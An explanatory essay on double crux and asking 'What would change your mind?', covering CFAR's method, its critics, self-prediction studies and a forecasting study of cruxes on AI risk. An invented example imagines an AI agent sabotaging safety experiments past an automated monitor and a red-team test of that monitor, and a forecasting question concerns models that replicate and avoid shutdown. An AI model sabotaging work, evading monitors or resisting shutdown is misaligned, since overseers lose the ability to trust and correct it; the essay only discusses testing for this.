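# Asking "What would change your mind?" in debates about AI alignment

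## What the question asks and how a conversation is built on it

Asking someone "What would change your mind?" is a way to find out which of their reasons their view depends on. Writers on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, ask it of each other and themselves. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, teaches double crux, a method for two people that starts from the same question. Many of these people also argue about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and they have used the question in those arguments too.

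The question comes from a familiar frustration. A mother says that schools should require uniforms because they cost less than ordinary clothes. A neighbour shows her a price list on which the uniform costs more. She accepts this but still wants uniforms. She may have been sincere in giving price as a reason when somebody asked, but her opinion did not depend on it.

### Reasons people give and reasons they rely on

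Eliezer Yudkowsky described the same thing from the receiving end in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). Some people dismissed his claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, citing his lack of a PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason, since the objection did not come up when he wrote about human reasoning. He expected that if he earned a PhD, the same people would ask for a tenured post at a major university instead.

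Yudkowsky's example of someone who had met such a demand was Eric Drexler, an early proponent of molecular nanotechnology. Critics told Drexler to supply technical details or come back with a doctorate. He spent six years on the details and got the doctorate, but Yudkowsky had not heard of any critic who changed their mind. This is weak evidence, since Yudkowsky doesn't report asking them, and a missing credential can reasonably lower a stranger's confidence without settling the matter. It is still useful to check, as he did, whether a person raises the objection everywhere it applies and whether they would change their view if someone met it.

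Yudkowsky used "true reason" to mean whatever caused the rejection when it first happened. He thought this was often a snap association with science fiction or doomsday cults, and that the verbal justification came afterwards. When a disagreement between two careful people outlasts the first exchange, he expected its sources to be hard to convey or hard to admit, such as specialist knowledge, professional habits, an intuition from experience, or fear that an old mistake will come out. If both sides could easily explain their reasons, they would probably have settled the disagreement at their first meeting.

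CFAR built a class around a closely related idea, double crux, which it counts among the techniques it developed entirely itself rather than took from academic literature. Ray, a LessWrong writer who likes the method, thought it less original. People had long tried to work out what they really disagreed about and then test it, and in his view CFAR mostly added a name, a procedure and the demand that people do this routinely.

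Duncan Sabien, then an instructor at CFAR, wrote the public explanation of double crux. LessWrong (2016) published it on 29 November as a strategy for "resolving disagreement". The version now on the site is dated 2 January 2017 and has a more modest title, *Double crux: a strategy for mutual understanding*. CFAR put the same text on its own site, and it kept the class in its curriculum when it restarted workshops in late 2025 after a long break. In his handbook chapter, *Double Crux*, Sabien calls the method preliminary and says it has not yet been formally studied. Most of the advice below therefore rests on the experience of the people who teach the method.

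### Crux and double crux

A belief is a crux for you if changing your mind about it would also change your mind about the view under discussion. The EA Forum's entry *Crux* gives the example of a person who works on AI safety because they believe transformative AI will arrive within a few decades. If they stopped believing that, they would work on something else. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

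Sabien's essay explains this with school uniforms. The disputed view, A, is that middle school students should wear uniforms. The two people look for a second statement, B, that the person who accepts A believes and the other doesn't. Each of them would change their mind about A on learning that they were wrong about B. Sabien's example of B is that uniforms smooth out class distinctions, because rich and poor students can no longer judge each other so easily by their clothes. The imagined opponent calls this "optimistic bullshit". B should be more concrete than A and easier to check, though it may take several rounds to reach something that anybody could research.

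Once they have B, both people accept that if B is true then A is true, and that if B is false then A is false. These conditionals describe what the two of them would conclude given everything else they already believe. They don't make A and B logically equivalent, since uniforms could blur class distinctions perfectly and still be a bad idea if each one cost a month's wages.

CFAR counts agreement on the conditionals as success even when B stays in dispute. Suppose, for example, that two people would both have a credence (degree of belief, as a probability) of 95% in the uniform policy if they learned that B is true, and 10% if they learned that it is false. One is 90% sure of B, so her credence in the policy is about 87%. The other gives B only 15%, so his is about 23%. The 64-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about B, and a good study that settled B either way would bring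 them to the same credence. The conversation hasn't changed either person's credence, but they now know which study to look for.

That only works if the conditionals are accurate, and each conditional is a person's forecast of their own future opinion. Sabien's chapter allows for the forecast to be wrong. Someone may check B, find they were wrong about it, and notice that their belief in A has not changed, perhaps because they had other reasons they never stated.

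A belief can also pass the test without being the reason anyone came to the view. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern*, by Eli Tyre, another CFAR instructor, separated three cases. Suppose a woman would stop favouring school uniforms if she learned that they do not reduce bullying. She may have come to favour them because she read that they reduce bullying, in which case the refutation removes her original reason. She may instead have already favoured them, out of fondness for her own school, and believed the bullying claim because it fitted. The refutation may still move her, but it will leave her confused, since her original reason is untouched. Or a teacher she trusted may have told her both that uniforms are good and that they reduce bullying, and after the refutation she knows that something is wrong with what the teacher told her, but not how much. In each case she can truthfully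 say "that would change my mind". Yudkowsky was asking how someone came to hold a belief, whereas the crux test is about what would happen to the belief next, which is easier to check and is usually what the other person needs to know.

### Five steps, and then four moves

The handbook sets the method out in five steps.

1. Find a disagreement. It need not be a matter of yes and no; one person at 60% and another at 90% will do.
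2. Operationalize it, which means restating it as something people could observe or check. In place of "Steve should be more sociable", argue about whether Steve should have said hello when he got off the elevator yesterday. The handbook retells a story from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. The probabilities they had in mind ran from 20% to 80%.
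3. Seek cruxes. Each person lists their own before hearing the other's, and then they compare. They can also search aloud, saying what it would take for them to stop believing. If "why do I think this?" produces nothing, Sabien suggests describing the better world that you expect uniforms to bring about, and noticing what the description relies on.
4. Imagine both answers. CFAR calls this resonating. Each person supposes that B is true, then that it is false, and watches for a hesitation about what would follow.
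5. Repeat, looking for a crux of B, and then a crux of that.

Arguers normally avoid this kind of openness. Sabien points out that someone who wants to win has a motive to hide the structure of their beliefs, for instance by listing the one reason that matters among ten others, which the opponent then spends time rebutting. But each person knows their own beliefs far better than the opponent can guess them, so two people who both want to find the right answer save a great deal of effort by telling each other which reasons their beliefs depend on.

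Tyre has taught double crux more than anyone else at CFAR, and he does not endorse the five steps as a sequence. In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, he writes that people usually find a double crux when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them too, and seldom by comparing lists. He attributes about 60% of the method's power to being specific, and estimates that about half of disagreements disappear once people operationalize them. These are his impressions as a teacher, and he gives no counts to support them.

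Tyre's own version has four moves, and beginners practise it with a third person as facilitator. He illustrates it with a deliberately silly dispute about tea. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer. The facilitator first repeats this back to check that he has understood. He then asks whether she would be fine with people drinking tea if it turned out not to cause cancer. She says yes, so the claim is a crux for her. Next he asks Alex, who loves tea, whether he believes that it causes cancer, and Alex thinks that is crazy. Finally he asks whether Alex would change his mind about people drinking tea if it did cause cancer, however unlikely that seems. Alex says he would, so the claim is a crux for both of them, or a double crux, and they can repeat the process on whether tea causes cancer.

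Alex and Barbra always give the most convenient answer, but less convenient answers are informative too. If Barbra would still oppose tea after learning that it is harmless, her opposition doesn't depend on the cancer claim, and the facilitator should ask for another reason. If Alex already agrees that tea causes cancer, the claim can't explain why they disagree. If he disputes the claim but would still recommend tea even if it were true, the claim is a crux only for Barbra, and the next step is to find one for Alex.

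Real conversations are slower because people make their point in many paragraphs, which the facilitator has to condense into a sentence that the speaker accepts without reservation. A single move can take fifteen minutes, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for a conversation. He also doubts that most people learn the skill from CFAR's class, which lasts about an hour, and thinks he needs around three hours to teach one person the basics.

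### The same moves on an alignment question

In this invented example, Leila and Tomas work at an AI company. Tomas wants to let an AI agent run safety experiments overnight while an automated monitor watches it, with no human reading the work until morning. Leila is against this, and the first reason she gives is that the agent makes too many mistakes. A facilitator repeats her reason back and asks whether she would accept the plan if the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff do. She says no, because a more capable agent would worry her more. So error rates are not a crux, and the three can stop discussing them.

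Her second reason is that the agent might sabotage an experiment and the monitor would miss it. She says she would accept the plan if the monitor caught at least 95 in 100 cases of such sabotage. Tomas believes that it already does, but says he would drop the plan if it caught fewer than 80. So they have a double crux, but there is a gap in it, because a result of 88 would change neither of their minds. It is better to find that out before anyone runs the test.

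Then they imagine the results, and Leila finds that a score of 98 would still leave her uneasy. Her colleagues would have planted the sabotage themselves, and the agent might think of tricks they had not. She and Tomas rewrite the test so that another copy of the agent, instructed to get past the monitor, produces the cases. With that change, she says a score of 98 would shift her view.

### Where the conversation breaks

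Some people will not entertain the hypothetical. One commenter on Tyre's post imagined asking someone to suppose that vaccines caused autism. The person replies that vaccines don't cause autism, and repeats this when pressed. Someone who believes they do cause it likewise refuses to suppose that they don't. The commenter thought nearly everyone behaves this way about a core belief. The comments also include a warning for readers who think they are above this, suggesting that they replace tea with AGI (artificial general intelligence) and cancer with x-risk (existential risk, such as human extinction) in the example about tea and cancer.

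Tyre accepted much of this. Keeping "what if it were true" separate from "it is true" is a skill that some people may not have, and anyone can lose it as a conversation gets heated. In public, someone who says "that would change my mind" can also sound to a casual listener as if they half believe it already. He recommends practicing in calm conditions and offering your own cruxes first. He also looks for two questions that the other person is treating as one. He once asked a friend whether they would think differently about the Black Lives Matter protests if the leaders were wrong about how to bring about change, and the friend kept drifting away from the question. The friend saw the protests partly as a strategy and partly as an expression of pain, and feared that saying yes about the strategy would amount to telling people to suppress the pain. Once they had separated the two, the friend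 could answer that a mistaken strategy would not be enough to change their mind. Tyre admits that this was an easy case, because the friend trusted him and knew the method.

A pair can also find a double crux that doesn't help them resolve their disagreement. After a practice session with Tyre, a participant reported that he and his partner had disputed whether advertising is bad on the whole. Their crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. It passed the test, since either of them would have changed their mind about advertising if they had changed their mind about the crux, but it restated the original dispute. The participant thought they should have collected several cruxes and taken the most substantive one. Tyre was not sure what would have helped. Applying Sabien's requirement that B be more concrete than A would at least have exposed the problem. Tyre elsewhere narrows the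 same topic to whether beer commercials do more good than harm, which people can at least begin to investigate.

A sceptic who replied to Ray's explanation expected that people trying to be concrete would settle on something measurable that had little to do with their motives, such as agreeing that spanking is bad if and only if it correlates with lower lifetime earnings. The handbook's fourth step is meant to catch this mistake, because a person who honestly imagines the earnings study coming out the wrong way will probably notice that they don't care about the result. The same sceptic also raised a larger objection, that disagreements suited to the method are rare.

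Sometimes neither person knows the fact they need. A reader of the handbook chapter described a discussion much like one in which people who knew no medicine debated whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. The participants searched one another's beliefs for something testable when they should have opened a textbook.

Finally, the question can sound like a trap. Sabien distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people know the method and have agreed to use it, from a weak version in which only one of them does. To someone who is angry and sees you as the enemy, a request for their underlying reasons sounds like a request to show you where to attack. It sounds worse when the asker means it as a challenge, to show that no evidence could count against the other person's theory. Sabien suggests asking "What do you see that I don't?" instead, and adds that people can tell when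 the curiosity is fake.

Tyre gives similar advice, saying that people rarely change their minds when they feel caught in an inconsistency, but often do once they feel understood. One reader objected that exposing a real inconsistency is a favour, and that he would want to hear about it immediately. He may well be right about himself and others who have agreed to the exercise, but someone who hasn't agreed to it has no reason to take it as a favour.

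You can put the question to yourself first without the other person having to agree to anything. Yudkowsky wanted both parties to a disagreement to ask themselves privately, "Is this my true rejection?" Aloud, he would ask only whether an objection came from some intuition or professional habit, and he would let the other person consider more embarrassing possibilities, such as pride, in private. A reader of Tyre's post routinely does half of double crux by stating his view and what would change it. Tyre sometimes has participants in his sessions practice this by taking a list of statements of the form "A, because B" and checking whether they would still believe A without B.

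## Whether beliefs rest on cruxes at all

Everything so far assumes that people's views have cruxes. Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in a 2017 LessWrong post that views on contested questions mostly don't have them. In his view, a careful person weighs many considerations of moderate importance and can drop any one of them without giving up the view.

Lewis used the existence of God as an example of a disagreement in which an argument matters to both sides but is a crux for neither. He is sceptical, partly because of the argument from evil, which holds that a good and all-powerful God would not allow so much suffering. He expects he would stay fairly sceptical even if someone showed him that the argument fails. If he persuaded a believer that it works, he would not be surprised if she kept her faith on other grounds.

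For example, suppose someone starts at even odds on a claim and then meets six independent considerations, each of which doubles the odds in its favour. She ends at 64 to 1, or about 98%. If one of the six proves worthless, she is still at about 97%, and if it actually halves the odds, she is at about 94%.

A double crux is rarer still, because both people must have the same crux. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, who had a higher opinion of the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but Shulman might lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

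Lewis also thought that "changing your mind", in the sense of crossing from belief to disbelief, was the wrong thing to look for. The gap between 51% and near certainty usually matters more in practice than the gap between 49% and 51%. CFAR does let people look for cruxes behind a difference between, say, 60% and 90%. But if any shift in credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration is a crux and the term is redundant.

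He preferred a method he had seen very good philosophers use. Each person lists the considerations that most affect their credence, ranked by how much changing their mind about each would shift that credence, how much the two people disagree about it, and how open they are to changing their mind. They then work down the list, moving on when the next item looks more promising. The two can work on different items, so an atheist might attack the reply that God must allow evil for people to have free will, while a theist attacks the atheist's doubts about objective morality. They also tend to avoid debating foundational beliefs. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about euthanasia may well have a double crux in their moral theories, but neither is likely to abandon a moral theory in one conversation.

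Lewis thought that looking for cruxes could do harm. In his experience, skilled people usually agree on which considerations are relevant and which side each supports, but disagree about how much weight each deserves. Two people who focus on one issue may come to agree with each other but both end up further from the truth, because they gave it too much weight. For example, they could settle whether school uniforms hide class differences and never discuss what uniforms cost.

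### What CFAR's instructors replied

Tyre agreed with much of this. He said people often fail to find a double crux and can make progress without one. But he thought disputes come down to a single consideration more often than people expect, especially when two people with similar goals are deciding what to do.

His example was the acceleration due to gravity, which he believes is about 9.8 metres per second squared. He has read this in textbooks and measured it at school, and he trusts science in general. If he found out he was on the moon, that evidence would still be sound, but he couldn't use it to work out how fast things fall there. He thought many stubborn disagreements are like this. Each person has plenty of evidence, but they disagree about an assumption that determines which evidence matters.

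Tyre describes a lightly fictionalized case in which someone accepts everything you tell him about the damage climate change will do, but still doesn't care about cutting emissions. You eventually learn that he expects things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) will help, so more evidence of damage wouldn't change his mind.

This is a good answer to the claim that a belief with many supports can't have a crux, since the supports may all rely on the same assumption. But it doesn't show how often people disagree about such an assumption. Dan, another member of CFAR's staff, pointed out that everyone has cruxes that are no use in an argument. For example, a man who wants higher taxes in the UK would stop wanting them if he learned that the UK didn't exist, but nobody he argues with will dispute that it exists.

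Sabien disagreed with Lewis about how people reason. He thought that most people, most of the time, switch to a belief suddenly rather than carefully combining many pieces of evidence. They then collect more justifications, because twenty reasons sound much better than one, so in his view one reason far outweighs the rest. He accepted that LessWrong regulars, who try to avoid this, would probably get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant.

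Lewis replied that it is a fault for a belief to rest mostly on one reason, and that settling that reason doesn't correct the fault. He did allow that finding a crux could help diagnose it. Someone who finds that their view of a hard question depends on a single issue can check whether experts also think the question depends on that issue.

Unlike Sabien, Dan said that a typical belief has many cruxes. For example, Ron might drop his support for the tax rise if he came to think that inequality was not a problem, that the rise would badly damage the economy, or that the government would waste the money. Lewis focused on this difference. Someone who expects several cruxes should keep searching after finding the first, while someone who expects only one can stop there.

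Dan also made what is probably the best case for asking the question. In an ordinary argument, Alice and Bob each try to change the other's mind and have to guess what would work. If Alice instead looks for what would change her own mind, the topic is chosen by the person who knows most about what would persuade her. This doesn't require a single crux, or a shared one. Lewis's procedure also relies on people reporting on themselves, because nobody else can say how far a consideration would move them. He would mainly need to ask "How far would this move you?" instead of "Would this change your mind?"

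### Testing a crux with probabilities

Lewis proposed a test of whether the beliefs people call cruxes are cruxes. Suppose C is a strict crux for B, meaning that anyone who gives up C must give up B entirely. Then B can't be true without C, so your credence in B should be no higher than your credence in C.

In his example, someone is 90% sure that raising taxes is bad. Their supposed crux is that it would cause a recession, which they think is 60% likely. If the tax rise would not be bad without a recession, they can be at most 60% sure that it is bad, so 90% is too high. Several strict cruxes lower the limit further. If Ron's three cruxes were strict, independent and 80% likely each, he could be at most 51% confident that taxes should go up.

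Lewis expected people to break this rule often. He offered CFAR odds of 5 to 1 that people who knew the technique would give more than a quarter of the beliefs tested a higher credence than their crux. Dan said CFAR could not collect such data at the time.

The rule is correct, but it only binds strict cruxes, and most of the cruxes that people name are probably looser than that. Write P(B | C) for your credence in B supposing that C is true. Then

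P(B) = P(C) × P(B | C) + P(not C) × P(B | not C).

If C is a strict crux for B, P(B | not C) is zero, so P(B) can't exceed P(C). Suppose someone's P(C) is 0.6, P(B | C) is 0.95 and P(B | not C) is 0.4. Then their P(B) is 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73, which is higher than P(C). Lewis would count this as a violation. Yet if they learned that C is false, their confidence in B would fall from 73% to 40%, and most people would call that a change of mind.

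A weaker limit applies to these looser cruxes. If giving up C would take your credence in B below one half, your current credence in B must be less than halfway between your credence in C and certainty. At 60% for C, that means less than 80% for B. Lewis's tax example breaks even this limit. Someone who is 90% sure that the tax rise is bad, and 60% sure of a recession, must be at least 75% sure that the tax rise is bad assuming there is no recession. The recession is a reason for the view, but it can't be a crux on either definition. A fairer version of his bet would count only cases that break the weaker limit.

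### A crux may not be why you believe something

You can't tell from these numbers where a belief came from. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* distinguished cases where the crux causes the belief, results from it, or comes from the same source, and the numbers could be the same in all three. You can use them to work out how much the belief should change if C turns out to be false, but you would need to know how the belief formed to say what else should change with it.

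People can also be wrong about that history. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which the position of a pair of stockings influenced whether people chose it. In one of the article's imagined cases, Roberto says he chose his pair because it was the brightest. It wasn't, and he doesn't know what influenced him. He might sincerely add that he would have taken another pair if it had been brighter. That could be true, and brightness would then pass the test for a crux even though it had nothing to do with his choice. Another imagined participant, Swati, hears "Why did you choose these?" as a request to justify her choice and never tries to work out what caused it.

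Someone who is asked what would change their mind doesn't have to reconstruct the past, but they do have to predict their own reaction.

### How well people predict their own reactions

Klein and O'Brien's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports seven studies with more than 2,000 people. In one, 207 people recruited online saw small images of 40 paintings in a single style, and one of the paintings at full size. Half then viewed the paintings one at a time and said when they had decided whether they liked the style. The others predicted how many they would need to see. The predictions averaged 16.29 paintings, but the viewers needed an average of only 3.48. The viewers had to see all 40 regardless, so deciding early saved them no time.

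The pattern held when people judged others. Participants predicted they would need to see about 5.3 bad actions in a row before deciding someone was bad, while those who watched the actions come in decided after about 3.5. Most of the studies compared different groups of people, but one followed the same people through a five-day trial of an email service. They expected to make up their minds after 3.41 days on average and did so after 2.98, a much smaller error. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and it succeeded.

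These people were forming opinions about paintings and emails, with little at stake. Someone who is asked for a crux already has an opinion and may have defended it for years, so the error could easily be in the opposite direction.

Polling offers evidence closer to that situation. In 2017 a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that people often answer such questions by reporting how much they support the candidate, whether or not the news changed anything. They got more accurate answers, judged against randomized experiments, when they asked people what their attitude was given the information and then what it would have been without it. People asked "Would that change your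 mind?" may likewise report how strongly they hold their view. It is probably better to ask how sure they would be if C were true and then if it were false, much as CFAR's fourth step does.

Even then, people can be badly wrong about what would change their minds. Before the verdict in Donald Trump's New York criminal trial, researchers using a YouGov panel asked Americans how they would vote if he were found guilty and if he were not. About a tenth of his supporters said they would not vote for him if he were convicted. The verdict came on 30 May 2024, in the middle of a later round of the survey, so the researchers could compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after.

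Among the supporters who had said they would leave if he was convicted, about 66% still backed him just before the verdict. If they had predicted themselves correctly, that share should have dropped to around zero after the conviction, but it barely changed. These people had also been less reliable supporters in the months before, so their answers seem to have been a sign of weak support and to have revealed little about what would end it. Voters may have decided that the trial was unfair, which the question had not asked them to imagine. A crux conversation can go wrong in the same way if two people agree on what would change their minds but not on whom they would trust to establish it.

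### What CFAR measured

The best evidence for double crux would be that it helps people who use it. During the argument with Lewis, Dan posted figures from CFAR's workshops. Pairs of participants found a disagreement and tried the method for about 20 minutes, with staff nearby to help. Afterwards, 124 participants filled in a short form, and 49% said they had found a double crux. Those who said so rated the value of the conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, while the rest rated it at 7.56.

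Dan also reported how easily people had found an interesting disagreement to discuss, which made a bigger difference. His averages are enough to work out the value ratings for all four combinations:

| | Found a double crux | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found a disagreement easily | 8.35 (43 people) | 7.93 (43 people) |
| Had more trouble | 7.4 (18 people) | 6.8 (20 people) |

People who easily found a disagreement but no double crux rated their conversations higher than people who struggled to find a disagreement but then found a double crux. A good topic may explain much of what participants liked. The groups are small, and partners rated the same conversation, so the exact differences in ratings don't mean much.

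Sabien had said he would value the method highly if people could find a double crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards dropping it at 10% to 25%. The workshop figure of 49% falls in the higher range. But participants picked their own disagreements and judged for themselves whether they had succeeded, so the pair who argued about advertising could have ticked "yes" for a crux that only restated their dispute. Sabien also said he would lose much of his confidence if most of the people who reported a benefit later found that it had not lasted. Participants filled in the form at the end of class, too early to show whether any benefit lasted.

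In an informal comparison at one CFAR workshop, Tyre and a colleague taught half the participants double crux, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what good ones are like. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But Sabien pointed out that nobody had told his group to turn their disagreements into concrete observations or predictions. This is a serious confound, given that Tyre thinks about half of disagreements disappear once people do that, and the comparison may only show that it helps to be specific.

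Lewis thought that CFAR's staff should put little weight even on what they had seen themselves. They had designed and taught the method, and CFAR's income and reputation depended on its results. Participants had often paid a lot to attend, and might have credited the technique when they had just enjoyed the company. Sabien was upset that critics ignored the several hundred people who had learned the technique at workshops. Lewis answered that chiropractors have plenty of satisfied patients too, and that sincere people can still be biased. He wanted randomized trials with objective outcomes chosen in advance. He offered odds of 4 to 1 that if CFAR ever got a study through peer review, it would show no significant benefit on such an outcome.

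As of December 2026, no controlled study of double crux with people seems to have appeared. *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposed one, with a preregistered analysis and participants who had never heard of the method, but no results seem to have followed.

The closest comparison is in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which sets up two kinds of exchange between a pair of AI models. In a debate, each model has to defend its original answer to the end. In the alternative, both try to find the correct answer, and at each turn a model identifies a crux, revises its confidence and may switch sides. This has much the same problem as the workshop comparison, because if the second kind of exchange does better, the reason could be the crux, the shared goal or the freedom to concede.

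## How much a crux can narrow the dispute over AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, paid 22 people to look for cruxes about AI risk. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether looking for cruxes works better than ordinary argument. But the participants spent weeks on it and gave numerical answers, so one can calculate how much each crux mattered.

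In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) discussed threats to humanity for four months, but neither side moved the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other, so FRI ran a smaller and more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design the tests of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

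Eleven participants were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

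The project ran for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and then how likely a catastrophe would be if it was.

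### Expected revisions cancel out

FRI didn't ask how likely people would think the catastrophe was if the answer to the crux was no, because it could calculate that with the formula used to find the problem in Lewis's tax example. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes answer to the crux, P(U) must equal the average of P(U | C) and P(U | not C), weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is.

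Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. Their forecast falls to 6.2% if it does and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by probability, is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%).

This person will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that the good news never comes. That is consistent with their current forecast, because the likely rise is small and the unlikely fall is large. Expecting the forecast to rise on average would be inconsistent. Someone who expects to learn things that will leave them at 30%, and who trusts those reasons, should already be at 30%.

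A complete answer to "What would change your mind?" includes evidence that would raise the estimate of risk and evidence that would lower it. Someone who would worry more if an AI system resisted being shut down should worry a little less on learning that none has. The two changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% but would raise that to 1% after some alarming discovery, and thinks the discovery has a 1% chance of happening. Without the discovery, the sceptic's estimate falls only to about 0.09%. The same arithmetic limits how open-minded the sceptic can claim to be. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, because that possibility alone would put their estimate over 0.1%.

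One sceptic in the project started with a forecast of 0.000001%, and on a call asked how likely it was that events in the next seven years would change it. The answer was perhaps 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upwards. "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The sceptic had found a mistake by asking about evidence in both directions, before any of it arrived, and multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again.

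### Measuring what a question is worth

A crux matters more if it could change a forecast a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. FRI combined the size and likelihood of the change in a measure called value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects to learn about U from the answer to C.

It builds on the logarithmic score, a way of grading forecasts by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose your forecast was q and, after learning something, it is p. If p is right, you can expect your score to improve by

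D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

VOI is the average improvement over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

With logarithms to base 10, the person at 25% gains 0.0536 if the crux comes true and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of about 0.0127. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.244 for the same person, so the crux provides about 5% of that. FRI used logarithms because many sceptics were changing probabilities that were near zero, and it thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

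A question is worthless on this measure if its answer wouldn't change the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3%. She saw a 15% chance of two things both happening: AI featuring in most of the costliest cyberattacks by 2030, and a cyberattack killing or injuring at least a hundred people. If both happened, her forecast would still be 3%, so the question's VOI is zero.

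VOI concerns one person. To compare two people, FRI used value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer to a question is expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts. It is calculated in three steps:

1. Measure the current disagreement between forecasts a and b as D(a, b) + D(b, a). This is what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other is right.
2. Measure the disagreement again for each possible answer to C, and average the two results. The two people usually disagree about how likely C is, so FRI converts their probabilities to odds and takes the geometric mean.
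3. Subtract the expected disagreement from the current one.

A positive result means that they should end up closer together, and a negative one means that they should end up further apart.

### What the participants found

By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six gave the public and political response to AI risk as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention, so the news probably accounts for much of the small change in forecasts.

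The groups had different cruxes. The table gives the median VOI of some of the leading questions as a share of what the oracle would be worth.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their forecasts of catastrophe? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Have two major powers been officially at war for a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
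| Do experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Has METR or a similar group found certain dangerous capabilities in AI? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Are top superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

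These percentages are small partly because they are group medians for a single question. When Rosenberg and colleagues took each person's own best question, the median was 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. With only eleven people in each group, many of the rankings could be due to chance.

Some popular topics turned out not to matter. The median person in both groups would not have changed their forecast at all if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Other events would have mattered a lot but were judged unlikely. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters in succession, the second much larger than the first, but gave this only about a 0.25% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags and point out that people often call them cruxes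 too. Someone who asks "What would change your mind?" may well get a red flag in reply, which is a sincere answer but will probably never be tested.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between the groups was about METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. Participants were asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. FRI asked the question in a ten-minute and a one-hour version, and one or the other was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

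Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair with the median result, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22% chance of a yes. On FRI's logarithmic measure, their expected disagreement falls by 5.35%, or about one percentage point of the gap.

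Yael and Blake would both move in the same direction, and the gap would widen if METR found the capabilities. It narrows on average only because METR is more likely not to find them, which would reassure Yael. The rule about expected revisions also means that Yael can't expect to move towards Blake. If the chance of finding them is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If it is 15%, as Blake thinks, the expected gap is 20.9, because Blake thinks Yael overestimates that chance and that Yael's estimate of the risk will probably have to come down. So the narrowing comes from their disagreement over how likely the finding is, and each expects the answer to favour their own side.

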